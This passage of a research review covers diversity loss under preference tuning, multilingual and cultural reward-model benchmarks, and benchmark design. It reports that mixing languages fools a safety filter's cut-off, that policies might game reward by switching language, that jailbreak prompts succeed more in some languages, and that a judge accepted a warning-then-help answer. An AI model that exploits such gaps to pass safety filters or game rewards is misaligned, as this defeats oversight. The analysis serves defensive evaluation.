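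$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Developers usually choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to between the 10th and the 100th power. Suppose the starting model writes two answers equally often and 80% of raters prefer the first. With $\beta = 0.1$, the raters' 4-to-1 odds become $4^{10}$, about a million to one, and the policy writes the first answer 99.9999% of the time. If 55% prefer it, the policy still writes it 88% of the time, and only an exact tie leaves the original odds unchanged.

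Both calculations describe the ideal end of training, which real runs usually don't reach. They suggest different remedies. If typicality bias were the whole problem, better raters or a corrected reward model would solve it. Slocum and colleagues' argument applies even to perfectly fair raters, because the penalty for drifting from the original model does not preserve the balance of their opinions. Both effects can also favour the same text, such as a familiar opening that slightly more than half of raters like.

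Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. A DPO-tuned model often reused the same family relationship and the same name for the doctor, who is Dr Amelia in both printed examples.

### Where in training variety disappears

Training stages other than preference tuning can also narrow a model's writing. Kirk and colleagues found much less variety in summaries after RLHF than after supervised tuning, but *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that two closely related models, Think and Instruct, lost most of their variety at different stages. Both went through supervised tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Think's main loss came during supervised tuning, which left DPO little to remove, while Instruct's came during DPO. Reinforcement learning then made Think's answers more varied in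 meaning on most tasks, mainly code and summarisation, but narrowed Instruct's further.

A developer who compares only the finished model with the untuned one could therefore blame the wrong stage for the loss of variety. A third model in the same study, which had reinforcement learning without the other two stages, retained 93% of its variety. This suggests that optimising for a reward need not narrow output much, though this model was trained on verifiable rewards, which do not reflect raters' tastes as human preferences do.

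For stories, the result also depends on how variety is measured. On prompts from WritingPrompts, the finished models' stories had become more alike in meaning when their numerical representations were compared, but they still scored as distinct on a measure of whether texts make logically different claims. Stories with different events can still share a mood, a setting and a kind of ending, and a reader may well find them repetitive.

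Some clichés come directly from the training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Changing the preference labels might not remove this habit. The paper also cites evidence that supervised tuning preserved variety while DPO, a preference-tuning method, reduced it. After preference tuning, all the answers to a given question had essentially the same meaning for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA. But TruthfulQA consists of factual questions, for which agreement is often desirable.

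Different companies' models can also make the same choices, so switching models may not help a writer avoid a cliché. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) used a test of divergent thinking in which models list words as unrelated to one another as possible. On average, a model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three model families tested.

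### Can variety be restored?

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. In what Zhang and colleagues call verbalized sampling, the user asks for, for example, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. They reason that the most likely answer to "tell me a joke" is one stock joke, but asking for a range of jokes makes a varied list the most likely answer.

They compared this with asking for one text at a time and with asking for a plain list of five. The variety score is 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between texts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored their quality out of 100. These are averages over many models:

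| Task | Measure | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Variety | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems | Quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories | Variety | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories | Quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes | Variety | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes | Quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for several at once. Human raters found the same when they scored how different pairs of texts were, from 1 to 4. Pairs of jokes averaged 1.83 when the model wrote them one at a time, 2.93 in a plain list and 3.01 in a list with probabilities. For stories, the plain list made almost no difference to the raters' scores (2.74 and 2.76), and only the request for probabilities helped (3.06). But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on simple questions with many valid answers, asking for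 probabilities did about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the valid answers and the request with probabilities covered 87.2%.

The quality scores deserve some caution because they come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did no better than chance when judging new machine-written stories in Fein and colleagues' human study. The scores are reasonable evidence that the varied stories were not gibberish, but not that readers would enjoy them just as much.

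Even so, the tuned models could evidently still write the other stories, and tuning had mainly changed which one they wrote by default. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, the method recovered about two-thirds of an untuned model's variety without retraining. Variety increased 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones.

Another option is to change the tuning. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty for drifting from the starting model into two parts, one that keeps the policy's answers likely under that model and one that rewards variety. Developers can then strengthen the second without weakening the first. Doubling the weight on variety relative to the other part takes the square root of the tuned policy's odds, which would turn the split of 0.88 to 0.12 back into about 0.73 to 0.27.

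The usual way to get more varied text is to raise the temperature setting, which makes improbable words more likely at every step. But one badly chosen word can ruin a sentence. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the doctor stories turned into fragments of computer code. Slocum and colleagues' method reweights whole answers instead, so the most probable answers remain the most probable.

They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model tuned on HH-RLHF. Each of nine comparisons paired a measure of variety with a measure of quality, and the method gave a better balance than temperature in all nine. In six, it also beat every other sampling technique they tried. Quality eventually fell as they increased variety. The quality measures were a general chat benchmark, a reward model trained on HH-RLHF and closeness to the starting model, so none measures what readers thought of the stories.

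Other methods change which answers the training favours. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes DivPO, which favours rare, high-quality answers when building preference pairs, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds markers to the prompt and trains the model to answer differently for each one. *CreativityNeuro* adjusts the model's weights directly, which reduced the share of the ten favourite words by about 10 percentage points.

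Developers can also train on more human writing. Skobelev and colleagues compared how often two answers to the same prompt resembled each other when they came from one model and when they came from different people. On surveys, the rate for three of the four models was 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. After enough supervised tuning on human answers, all four came close to the human rate. Programming solutions also moved towards it, including those from models that had started out more varied than people. The study did not test fiction, but tuning on a large collection of stories by many authors might have a similar effect.

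### When narrower writing is an advantage

More variety can lower quality. Suppose raters pick the better of two answers 75% of the time and make a mistake the rest of the time. A policy that reproduced their votes in proportion would give the worse answer a quarter of the time. Tuning with $\beta = 0.1$ would make the worse answer extremely rare, much as a majority vote cancels out individual errors. Slocum and colleagues suggest that copying raters' mistakes is one reason why pushing variety too far lowered quality, given how often raters disagree about HH-RLHF.

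In the mathematics experiments, standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where its most common approach was usually right. But on the hardest school problems, with 128 attempts at each, the more varied model did 10% better because its attempts covered more approaches.

Something similar applies to a reader. Imagine one model that writes the same story every time, which the reader has a 90% chance of liking, and another whose stories differ and each have a 60% chance. Someone who wants a single bedtime story should use the first model. Someone who asks for five stories and keeps the best still has a 90% chance with the first, because the other four are copies, but with the second the chance is

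$$1 - 0.4^5 \approx 99\%$$

if the five are independent. Narrow output therefore suits a reader who wants one dependable text, such as a thank-you letter or a product description in a standard format. It is a drawback for a novelist looking for ideas, or for a teacher whose thirty pupils all ask for help with the same assignment. Skobelev and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. Each reader of a single story was better off, while anyone who read the whole collection had less to choose from.

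The argument for reliability also assumes that tuning makes the model produce the better text. This is fair when raters disagree because of mistakes and the reward model is accurate. With fiction, much of the disagreement is a real difference in taste, so if a policy always follows the majority, the same minority will be disappointed every time. And if the reward model agrees with professional writers on only 54% of pairs, as Li and colleagues' classifier did, the story it scores higher is nearly as likely to be the worse of the two as the better.

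## How far can the existing broader benchmarks be trusted?

Benchmarks that go beyond English conversation work best for comparing two answers to the same question in the same language. They are much less reliable for comparing results across languages or choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning.

### Questions that began in English

M-RewardBench consists of translated English questions, and even a perfect translation can stop making sense in its new setting. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a joint safety test by government institutes. A Canadian team checked the Cantonese version and judged the answers by Canadian law. One prompt tried to get a model to help infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so there was no copyright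 to infringe. Part of the test came from Japan rather than an English-speaking country, so models had to answer questions in Telugu about private individuals in Yokohama.

Two newer benchmarks use questions about local life. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) test whether an answer reads as if a native speaker had written it. They wrote question templates with blanks for details such as a nationality or a holiday. Native speakers from each region translated the templates and filled in the blanks. Language models then wrote two answers to each question, and at least three annotators rated them from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, fit with local expressions and manners, or accuracy about local facts, depending on the question.

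The result is 6,423 preference pairs in 47 language varieties, with European and South American Spanish counted separately. The annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Judge models often disagree with human raters on MENLO. Whitehouse and colleagues checked whether a model's ratings of two answers favoured the same one as the human ratings, or tied when the human ratings tied. Guessing among the three outcomes would be right about a third of the time. The best model without training on MENLO, GPT-4.1, was right 59.2% of the time when it saw both answers together, but only 41.7% when it rated them separately. Training Llama 4 Scout on MENLO's human ratings raised its accuracy from 56.3% to 62.6%. A judge trained only on the English ratings did worse across the 47 varieties.

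MENLO shows that judges struggle overall, but it is less reliable on which languages they struggle with most. The test set has only about 38 pairs per language variety, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 16 points. One trained judge scored 37.9% in Bengali and 82.1% in Turkish, a difference too large to be chance, but the ranking of the languages in between is unreliable. Scores for the small genres in WritingPreferenceBench are imprecise for the same reason.

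The templates were also originally in English, and some are written from a visitor's point of view. One is about how to help a host family prepare for a holiday, and another is about how to ask politely for a second helping at a friend's family gathering. People who grew up with these customs would probably ask about other things.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CARB, a benchmark that tests reward models on ten cultures. It has 8,576 questions about everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. The cultures are named after languages, so Spain and Mexico count as one culture, and so do Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan.

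Much of CARB also started in English. GPT-4o wrote questions from English reference material about everyday customs, then translated them along with questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. Three human annotators corrected the results. The researchers had a language model write right answers from accurate notes about the culture and wrong answers from notes that did not match.

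The best reward model, a large Qwen3 model used as a judge, picked the right answer 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best classifier reached 73.0%. Questions about values were the hardest.

Some reward models may get their benchmark scores through shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues edited answers from three of the cultures and checked how the models' scores for those answers changed. The best models' scores changed most when the researchers altered the cultural content, while weaker models' scores changed more when the researchers removed the name of the culture, rephrased a sentence or switched the language.

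Training can raise CARB scores quickly, which makes shortcuts a greater concern. When the researchers retrained an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model on their own data, its accuracy rose from 54.6% to 75.5% on three of CARB's languages, but only from 77.8% to 79.2% on M-RewardBench. The model may have learned a good deal about the cultures, or learned to recognise answers written from the wrong notes.

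Translated tests still make it easier to attribute a drop in accuracy to the language, because the questions are the same in every language. MENLO's questions differ between languages, so if a judge does worse in Bengali than in Turkish, the Bengali questions may be harder. Translation also does less harm to questions about code, such as a sorting function, than to questions about customs, such as weddings.

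### Scores that shift with the language

Evaluator models score the same questions and answers differently in different languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) gave four judge models and four reward models the same material in 23 languages. The judges' average ratings differed between languages by up to about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, and English, Italian and French the lowest.

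The reward models tended to score responses more generously in languages with less text on the web (rank correlation −0.81). One might expect the opposite, since language models usually perform worse in such languages. Of the 23 languages, even the one with the least text has far more than Hausa or Igbo.

Pairwise accuracy cannot detect this kind of shift, because raising the scores of two Hindi answers by the same amount does not change which is higher. But a safety filter that accepts every answer above a fixed score will then accept more Hindi answers.

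Zhou and colleagues set one cut-off for all languages, at the level that half of the answers exceed. The share of answers that passed differed between languages by up to about 43 percentage points. Even among languages where accuracy was above 95%, the gap reached 34 points.

In one case, a Skywork reward model ranked 93% of English safety pairs correctly and 87% of Ukrainian ones. With the same cut-off score for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One question asked why free speech leads to hate speech, and the rejected answer agreed with that premise. The model ranked this answer below the better one in both languages, but scored it −4.51 in English, which failed the cut-off, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, which passed.

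How much this matters depends on what the scores are used for. Bradley–Terry training does not fix the overall level of a reward model's scores, so a shift between languages is consistent with the training objective. The shift does not affect best-of-n selection among Hindi answers or the choice of Hindi pairs for DPO. Most of the multilingual tuning experiments compared two answers in the same language, so it would not distort their win rates either.

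The shift is a problem when scores from different languages are compared. Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy might learn to get more reward by switching language, although they did not test this. The shift is also harder to justify in judge models, because their instructions define each score from 1 to 5 in a way that should not depend on the language.

Part of the explanation may be that evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain. Languages whose text was less predictable to the underlying model also got higher scores. But language still affected scores after the researchers controlled for predictability. Within a single language, less predictable chat answers usually got lower scores, so uncertainty cannot be the whole cause.

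Translation could also play a part. Zhou and colleagues describe the translated material as professional human work, whereas Gureja and colleagues produced it with Google Translate and then filtered it. The versions therefore differ slightly, though bad translations would probably lower scores rather than raise them.

A simple correction, subtracting each language's typical shift, reduced the gap in acceptance by 60.9% on average. But the correction requires knowing which language a text is in, and people can exploit this by mixing languages. When the researchers wrapped Hindi content in English, a language detector classified 44% of the prompts as English. Applying the English cut-off to such mixed text raised acceptance from 50% to 75%.

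The effect also appeared in two other judges, with gaps of 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 30 to 33 for Qwen3 32B. Neither is among today's strongest models, which may do better.

### Where judges and people disagree

Checking whether a judge is right requires people who speak the language. Vij and colleagues describe a joint exercise that did this in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). A third model judged the answers, and human annotators then checked them.

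Human ratings showed that safeguards were usually slightly stronger in English. Averaged over languages, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model answered only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably.

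The English lead did not extend to privacy, where English scored about 8 points below the best-scoring other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the difference, but the result shows that English safeguards are not always the strongest.

The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages:

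| Language | Answers on which judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

The most common cause of disagreement between the judge and the annotator was an answer that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, but the annotator did not accept it.

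The disagreement in Japanese is larger than the gap between English and most other languages, so a ranking of languages based only on this judge could be wrong. That is a good reason to prefer the human verdicts.

Swahili had less disagreement than Japanese or French, so languages with fewer resources did not always have more of it. But the figures are not fully comparable, because the Cantonese set left out jailbreaking, which caused the most disagreement in every other language where the institutes tested it. Each language also had its own small group of annotators, so a high figure may reflect strict annotators rather than a poor judge. The main results come from a single run on two older models.

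Judge models can also exaggerate how much tuning helps. Whitehouse and colleagues used a judge trained on MENLO to tune a small Qwen3 model, then had a second trained judge and human raters compare it with the original in ten languages. The second judge preferred the tuned model 69.7% of the time, while the human raters preferred it 55.7% of the time and the original 35.2%. The tuned model's average rating was 0.86 points higher than the original's when scored by the judge, but only 0.36 points higher when scored by the human raters. The many win rates based on judge models alone may be inflated in the same way.

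### Different preferences in one language

Most benchmarks assume that one answer is better for everybody. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, instead test whether a reward model can adjust to what a particular user wants, using only English. They describe an answer's style on five dimensions, each with five levels:

- formality, from casual to highly formal
- conciseness, from terse to verbose
- technicality, from lay language to highly specialised
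- objectivity, from highly subjective to strictly objective
- structural coherence, from fragmented to rigorous.

For each of 1,097 original prompts, language models wrote four answers in clearly different styles. A model then wrote four new prompts, each suited to one of the answers. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", one new prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, to check whether the reward model ranks the answers in the same order when only the wording changes.

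This design is good at exposing shortcuts. Each of the four answers is the right one exactly once, so a reward model that always prefers the longest answer, or has any other fixed preference, picks the right one 25% of the time and gets half of the pairwise comparisons right. The table shows this baseline beside some of the results.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Right answer picked from four | Same order for all paraphrases |
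|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed taste (calculated) | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork V2 8B, a classifier | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, rating one at a time | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The best reward models clearly adapt to the request, but they still choose the wrong answer about half the time. Greater size does not solve this, since the 8-billion-parameter classifier does as well as the far larger Qwen3 model and is much more consistent. Consistency is useful only with accuracy, because a model that ignored the request entirely would be perfectly consistent.

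Skywork was also less accurate outside conversation. It ranked 73.1% of pairs correctly in chat, 67.7% in writing and 65.9% in reasoning, which includes code.

It is uncertain how well these results reflect real users. Language models wrote all the answers and new prompts, and other models did most of the checking, although people inspected a fifth of the items. Zhou and Li report no human score, so the best achievable accuracy is unknown and may be well below 100%. The prompts also state or strongly hint at what the user wants, so RMGAP does not test the harder case where two people type the same words but prefer different answers.

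### From a good score to a good policy

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether better reward models produce better policies. It compared four reward models that differed in size and training data, using each to pick the best of 16 answers and then to tune Tülu 2 13B with PPO. Before tuning, the policy solved 46.0% of school mathematics problems and averaged 56.8 over a broad set of tests.

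| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | Mathematics after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback only | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0% | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0% | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback only | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0% | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5% | 61.8 |

Ivison and colleagues found that all four reward models improved the policy by similar amounts, and the one with the highest RewardBench score improved it least. They report no correlation coefficient, but their figures give about −0.35 between RewardBench score and the overall average after PPO. Four reward models are too few for this to be meaningful. The best policy's small lead came mainly from mathematics.

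An overall average can also hide losses on one kind of task. When Ivison and colleagues tuned the same policy on HH-RLHF with DPO, its average rose from 56.8 to 58.1, largely because truthfulness rose from 56.6 to 65.6, but its coding score fell from 45.1 to 43.6. With PPO and a smaller sample of HH-RLHF, coding rose slightly, to 45.9. As PPO training continued, scores from a judge model on general chat kept improving while mathematics and exact instruction-following got worse.

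Larger studies find a clear link between benchmark scores and best-of-n results. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models that scored higher on its test also gave larger gains in code and mathematics. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 for RewardBench 2, also for best-of-n selection.

For PPO they give no coefficient, but one can calculate a correlation of 0.72 from their published scores for 17 reward models. Three of those models were deliberately bad, trained on data with reversed labels, and without them the correlation is −0.72. For the other 14, the correlation with best-of-16 results is still positive, at 0.66.

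A few of the runs show how this happens. The policy was a version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 before PPO.

| Reward model built from | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, a weaker version | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, reversed labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |

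The reward model with the highest benchmark score improved the policy barely more than one trained on reversed labels. A reward model that scored much lower, but was built from the same base model as the policy, raised the policy's average by 6 points. The negative correlation therefore reflects the top scorers' use of a different base model from the policy's, and does not mean that accuracy is harmful. Malik and colleagues found much the same pattern with RewardBench, *RM-Bench* and another established benchmark, so the problem is not limited to their own test.

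CARB provides the main evidence on the other side. Zhang and colleagues also used 17 reward models to tune a version of Tülu 3 8B with reinforcement learning, then gave the resulting models three tests of cultural knowledge. CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the results (a correlation of at least 0.77), while M-RewardBench scores accounted for less than 10%.

A benchmark may therefore predict the results of reinforcement learning well when it closely resembles the final test. But Zhang and colleagues' reward models came from various base models, and in Malik and colleagues' experiments that was enough to stop benchmark scores from predicting the results. The two studies used different algorithms, training prompts and final tests, and nobody has yet worked out which of these explains the conflict. Malik and colleagues advise developers using PPO to apply the top-ranked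 reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than download the reward model itself.

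## What would a benchmark need in order to test robustness?

A benchmark for robustness would need to test every task in every language, compare each tuned model with the model it was tuned from, and collect enough human judgements to distinguish real failures from noise. None of the broadest public preference datasets does all of this.

### Crossing languages with tasks

A benchmark could cross ten languages with four kinds of task (conversation, code, creative writing and refusal), which gives 40 combinations, such as Swahili conversation or Hausa code. Several of the languages should have little text available, because there is the least evidence for them.

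The reason for filling every cell is that two changes can be harmless separately and damaging together. Here are invented accuracy figures for a reward model trained on English conversation:

| | Conversation | Code |
|---|---|---|
| English | 75% | 74% |
| Swahili | 73% | 55% |

Accuracy is 75% on English conversation, 74% on English code and 73% on Swahili conversation. On Swahili code it is 55%, which is 17 points lower than it would be if the losses from changing language and changing task simply added up. Perhaps the model understands Swahili well enough to judge small talk but not a precise description of what a program should do.

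The four cells average about 69%, but a model that scored 69% in every cell would have the same average. Separate averages for languages and tasks would also be misleading. The averages of 64% for Swahili and 64.5% for code suggest that the model is bad at both, although it handles Swahili conversation and English code well and is weak only at Swahili code. A benchmark that tested English code and Swahili conversation but not Swahili code would miss that weakness.

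Crossing languages with tasks also helps when one task is harder than another. If code pairs are difficult to judge in any language, accuracy will be low for both English and Swahili code, but the gap between them will still show the effect of language. Lee and colleagues used this kind of design in ROK-FORTRESS to separate the effects of language and national setting.

A benchmark would need preference pairs collected in the same way for every language and task. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used one company's annotators for the English and code pairs and another's for the other languages. The second company's annotators chose "slightly better" more often. That could reflect their training or easier prompts, so a difference between English and Korean in this dataset may have little to do with the languages themselves.

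### The baseline and the drop

To test whether preference tuning transfers to other languages, a benchmark needs to score the starting model as well as the tuned one. Suppose a tuned model wins 60% of comparisons with a fixed rival in English and 40% in Swahili. If the starting model won 50% and 30%, tuning added 10 points in both languages, and the lower Swahili score comes from a weaker starting point. If the starting model won 50% and 40%, tuning added 10 points in English but none in Swahili, even though the tuned model's scores are the same.

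The main measure is the drop in performance from the training setting. For a reward model, this is its accuracy on English conversation minus its accuracy in the cell. For a policy, it is its gain over the starting model on English conversation minus its gain in the cell.

A benchmark should test policies as well as reward models, because the two tests can give opposite rankings. In the *HelpSteer3-Preference* experiments, a reward model trained only on non-English pairs scored 82.4% on *RM-Bench*, against 79.9% for one trained on English and code pairs. But tuning Llama 3.3 70B with the English-and-code reward model raised its ArenaHard score from 62.4 to 87.0, while the non-English one raised it only to 69.8. Part of that gap may arise because the policies were tuned on different prompts, and part because the English-and-code reward model was much more biased towards long answers.

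### The worst cell and the human ceiling

Researchers should report the worst cell's score separately, because good results in French don't help someone who writes in Hausa. But the lowest of 40 scores is partly due to chance. If a reward model's true accuracy were 75% in every cell, its lowest score would average about 66% with 100 pairs per cell and about 72% with 1,250. Researchers should therefore retest the worst cell on new pairs before calling it a failure.

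A benchmark also needs an estimate of the highest score any model could achieve in each cell, or the ceiling. A reward model that scores 66% where the ceiling is 70% has achieved 80% of the possible improvement over guessing, while one that scores 70% where the ceiling is 90% has achieved only half. To estimate the ceiling, researchers need at least two people to judge the same pairs independently, and must measure their agreement before discarding difficult pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports very high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.90 for code and 0.86 for other languages. But it calculated these figures after keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair and removing pairs on which even those differed widely. Ordinary users probably disagree more than the figures suggest.

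A benchmark needs to evaluate code with both tests and human judgments. The annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* considered comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the dataset's code pairs scored 65.5% on *RM-Bench*'s code questions, while one trained only on its science and mathematics pairs scored 68.5%.

### Refusal, variety and rankings

To expose over-refusal, each refusal cell needs harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones, and should report the refusal rates for both. Ordinary prompts are not enough. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people compared answers in seven languages on five criteria, including safety. They rated 94.6% of the pairs equally safe, so those pairs are almost useless for testing whether a judge can recognise a dangerous answer.

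For creative writing, the model should write several stories for each prompt. Readers can rate the quality of the stories, and the benchmark can report how similar the stories are to one another, with the starting model's stories for comparison. A similar measure for code is how much a model gains from many attempts at a problem instead of one.

The most useful result in a comparison of tuning methods may be the number of cells in which the winner on English conversation still wins. Small leads should count as ties. Among the twelve judge models that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall but led in only 12 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion. Some of that variation comes from the wording of the judging prompt. Across three versions of the prompt, the same judge came first every time in only 4 of the 35 combinations. A change of winner between English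 and Swahili is therefore weak evidence unless it also appears when the prompt is reworded.

A benchmark would still need human annotators even if it used a panel of judge models. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with the human annotators (kappa 0.46 versus 0.28), and their majority vote was slightly worse than the best single judge. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five judges agreed with one another but disagreed with the human annotator. A judge model can also exaggerate the gains from tuning, as Whitehouse and colleagues found with MENLO.

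### How many judgements?

Suppose the benchmark should detect a fall in accuracy from 75% in English conversation to 70% in another cell. The number of pairs needed in each cell is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is 0.75 and $p_2$ is 0.70. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The answer is about 1,250 pairs per cell, or 50,000 for 40 cells.

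Several things can raise this number:

- Each of the 39 other cells has its own comparison with English conversation, so about two would give false alarms even if nothing had changed. A strict correction for this raises the requirement to about 2,600 pairs per cell.
- Measuring the extra loss from a combination involves four cells instead of two. Detecting an extra loss of 5 points takes about 2,400 pairs per cell, although about 220 would be enough for the 17-point loss in the Swahili example.
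- Harmful answers may be rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that it takes about 4,670 prompts per model to detect a fall in the rate from 1% to 0.5%. XSTest's 250 safe prompts are the ones that reveal over-refusal, and a set of that size has only a 15% chance of detecting such a fall. If the rate falls from 8% to 4%, about 550 prompts are enough.

The formula also assumes the pairs are independent. *PRIMEAPE* has 200 Yoruba pairs, but they come from only 20 instructions, each with five answers paired in every possible way. Each answer appears in four pairs, so a judge that spots a terrible one gets all four right. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem by treating all variants of a question as one unit when it estimates the error. It also cites an estimate that typical evaluations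 report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

A benchmark should state the smallest difference it can reliably detect in each cell, as *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) recommends for tests of compressed models. Even if *PRIMEAPE*'s 200 Yoruba pairs were independent, they could reliably detect only a fall of about 12 points or more.

### What matching saves and what it costs

Using the same pairs in every language reduces the number needed, because a hard pair is then hard in both languages and does not distort the comparison. The formula becomes

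$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the fall in accuracy and $d$ is the share of pairs that the reward model gets right in one language and wrong in the other. If its mistakes in the two languages were unrelated, $d$ would be 40% and the answer would again be 1,250. If $d$ is 20%, the answer is about 620, and 40 cells need about 25,000 pairs.

There is good evidence for savings of this size when two models answer the same questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard. In the median comparison, matching cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15, relative to the formula for unmatched questions in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). The saving may be smaller between languages, because translation can reverse many of a reward model's verdicts.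 It also applies only within a task, because a creative writing prompt has no equivalent in code.

Matching prompts across languages can mean that people in Nairobi judge questions written for someone in Ohio. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, their account of the ten-language test by government institutes, that literal translation is not enough. For example, English names left in a translated prompt turn it into a mixture of two languages. But they also warn that rewritten prompts are hard to make equivalent. Transcreation, which adapts a prompt to the local culture while keeping its intent, is a compromise between literal translation and rewriting.

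The loss may be small for everyday questions. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to translated prompts about travel, writing and similar subjects. Preferences differed greatly within each country, but the overall pattern was similar in all five. Questions about religion or local institutions might have produced larger differences.

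A benchmark could therefore have two parts. Matched pairs would measure how much accuracy falls between languages, and native speakers would write a separate set of local prompts. The local prompts would work well for comparing a tuned policy with its starting model, because both models answer the same questions. About 780 prompts are enough to distinguish a win rate of 55% from an even split.

The answers a benchmark compares have to differ in ways that people care about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of chatbot users struggling with a loss, some of whom would want an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one. If both answers are secular, the comparison cannot reveal this difference in preference. When models wrote four separate answers to a prompt, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse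 values at once raised this to 60%.

### How the broadest datasets compare

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons in five languages. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset can show how much people disagree before anyone filters the data. However, the annotators had to know some English, which may have excluded many Hindi speakers with different preferences.

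PRISM covers far more countries than Community Alignment. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who discussed subjects of their own choice with 21 language models and rated the answers. All the participants spoke English, and the models were instructed to keep answers to 50 words, which is too short for most stories and programs. *PRISM-X* (2026) builds on the same data to study personalised tuning.

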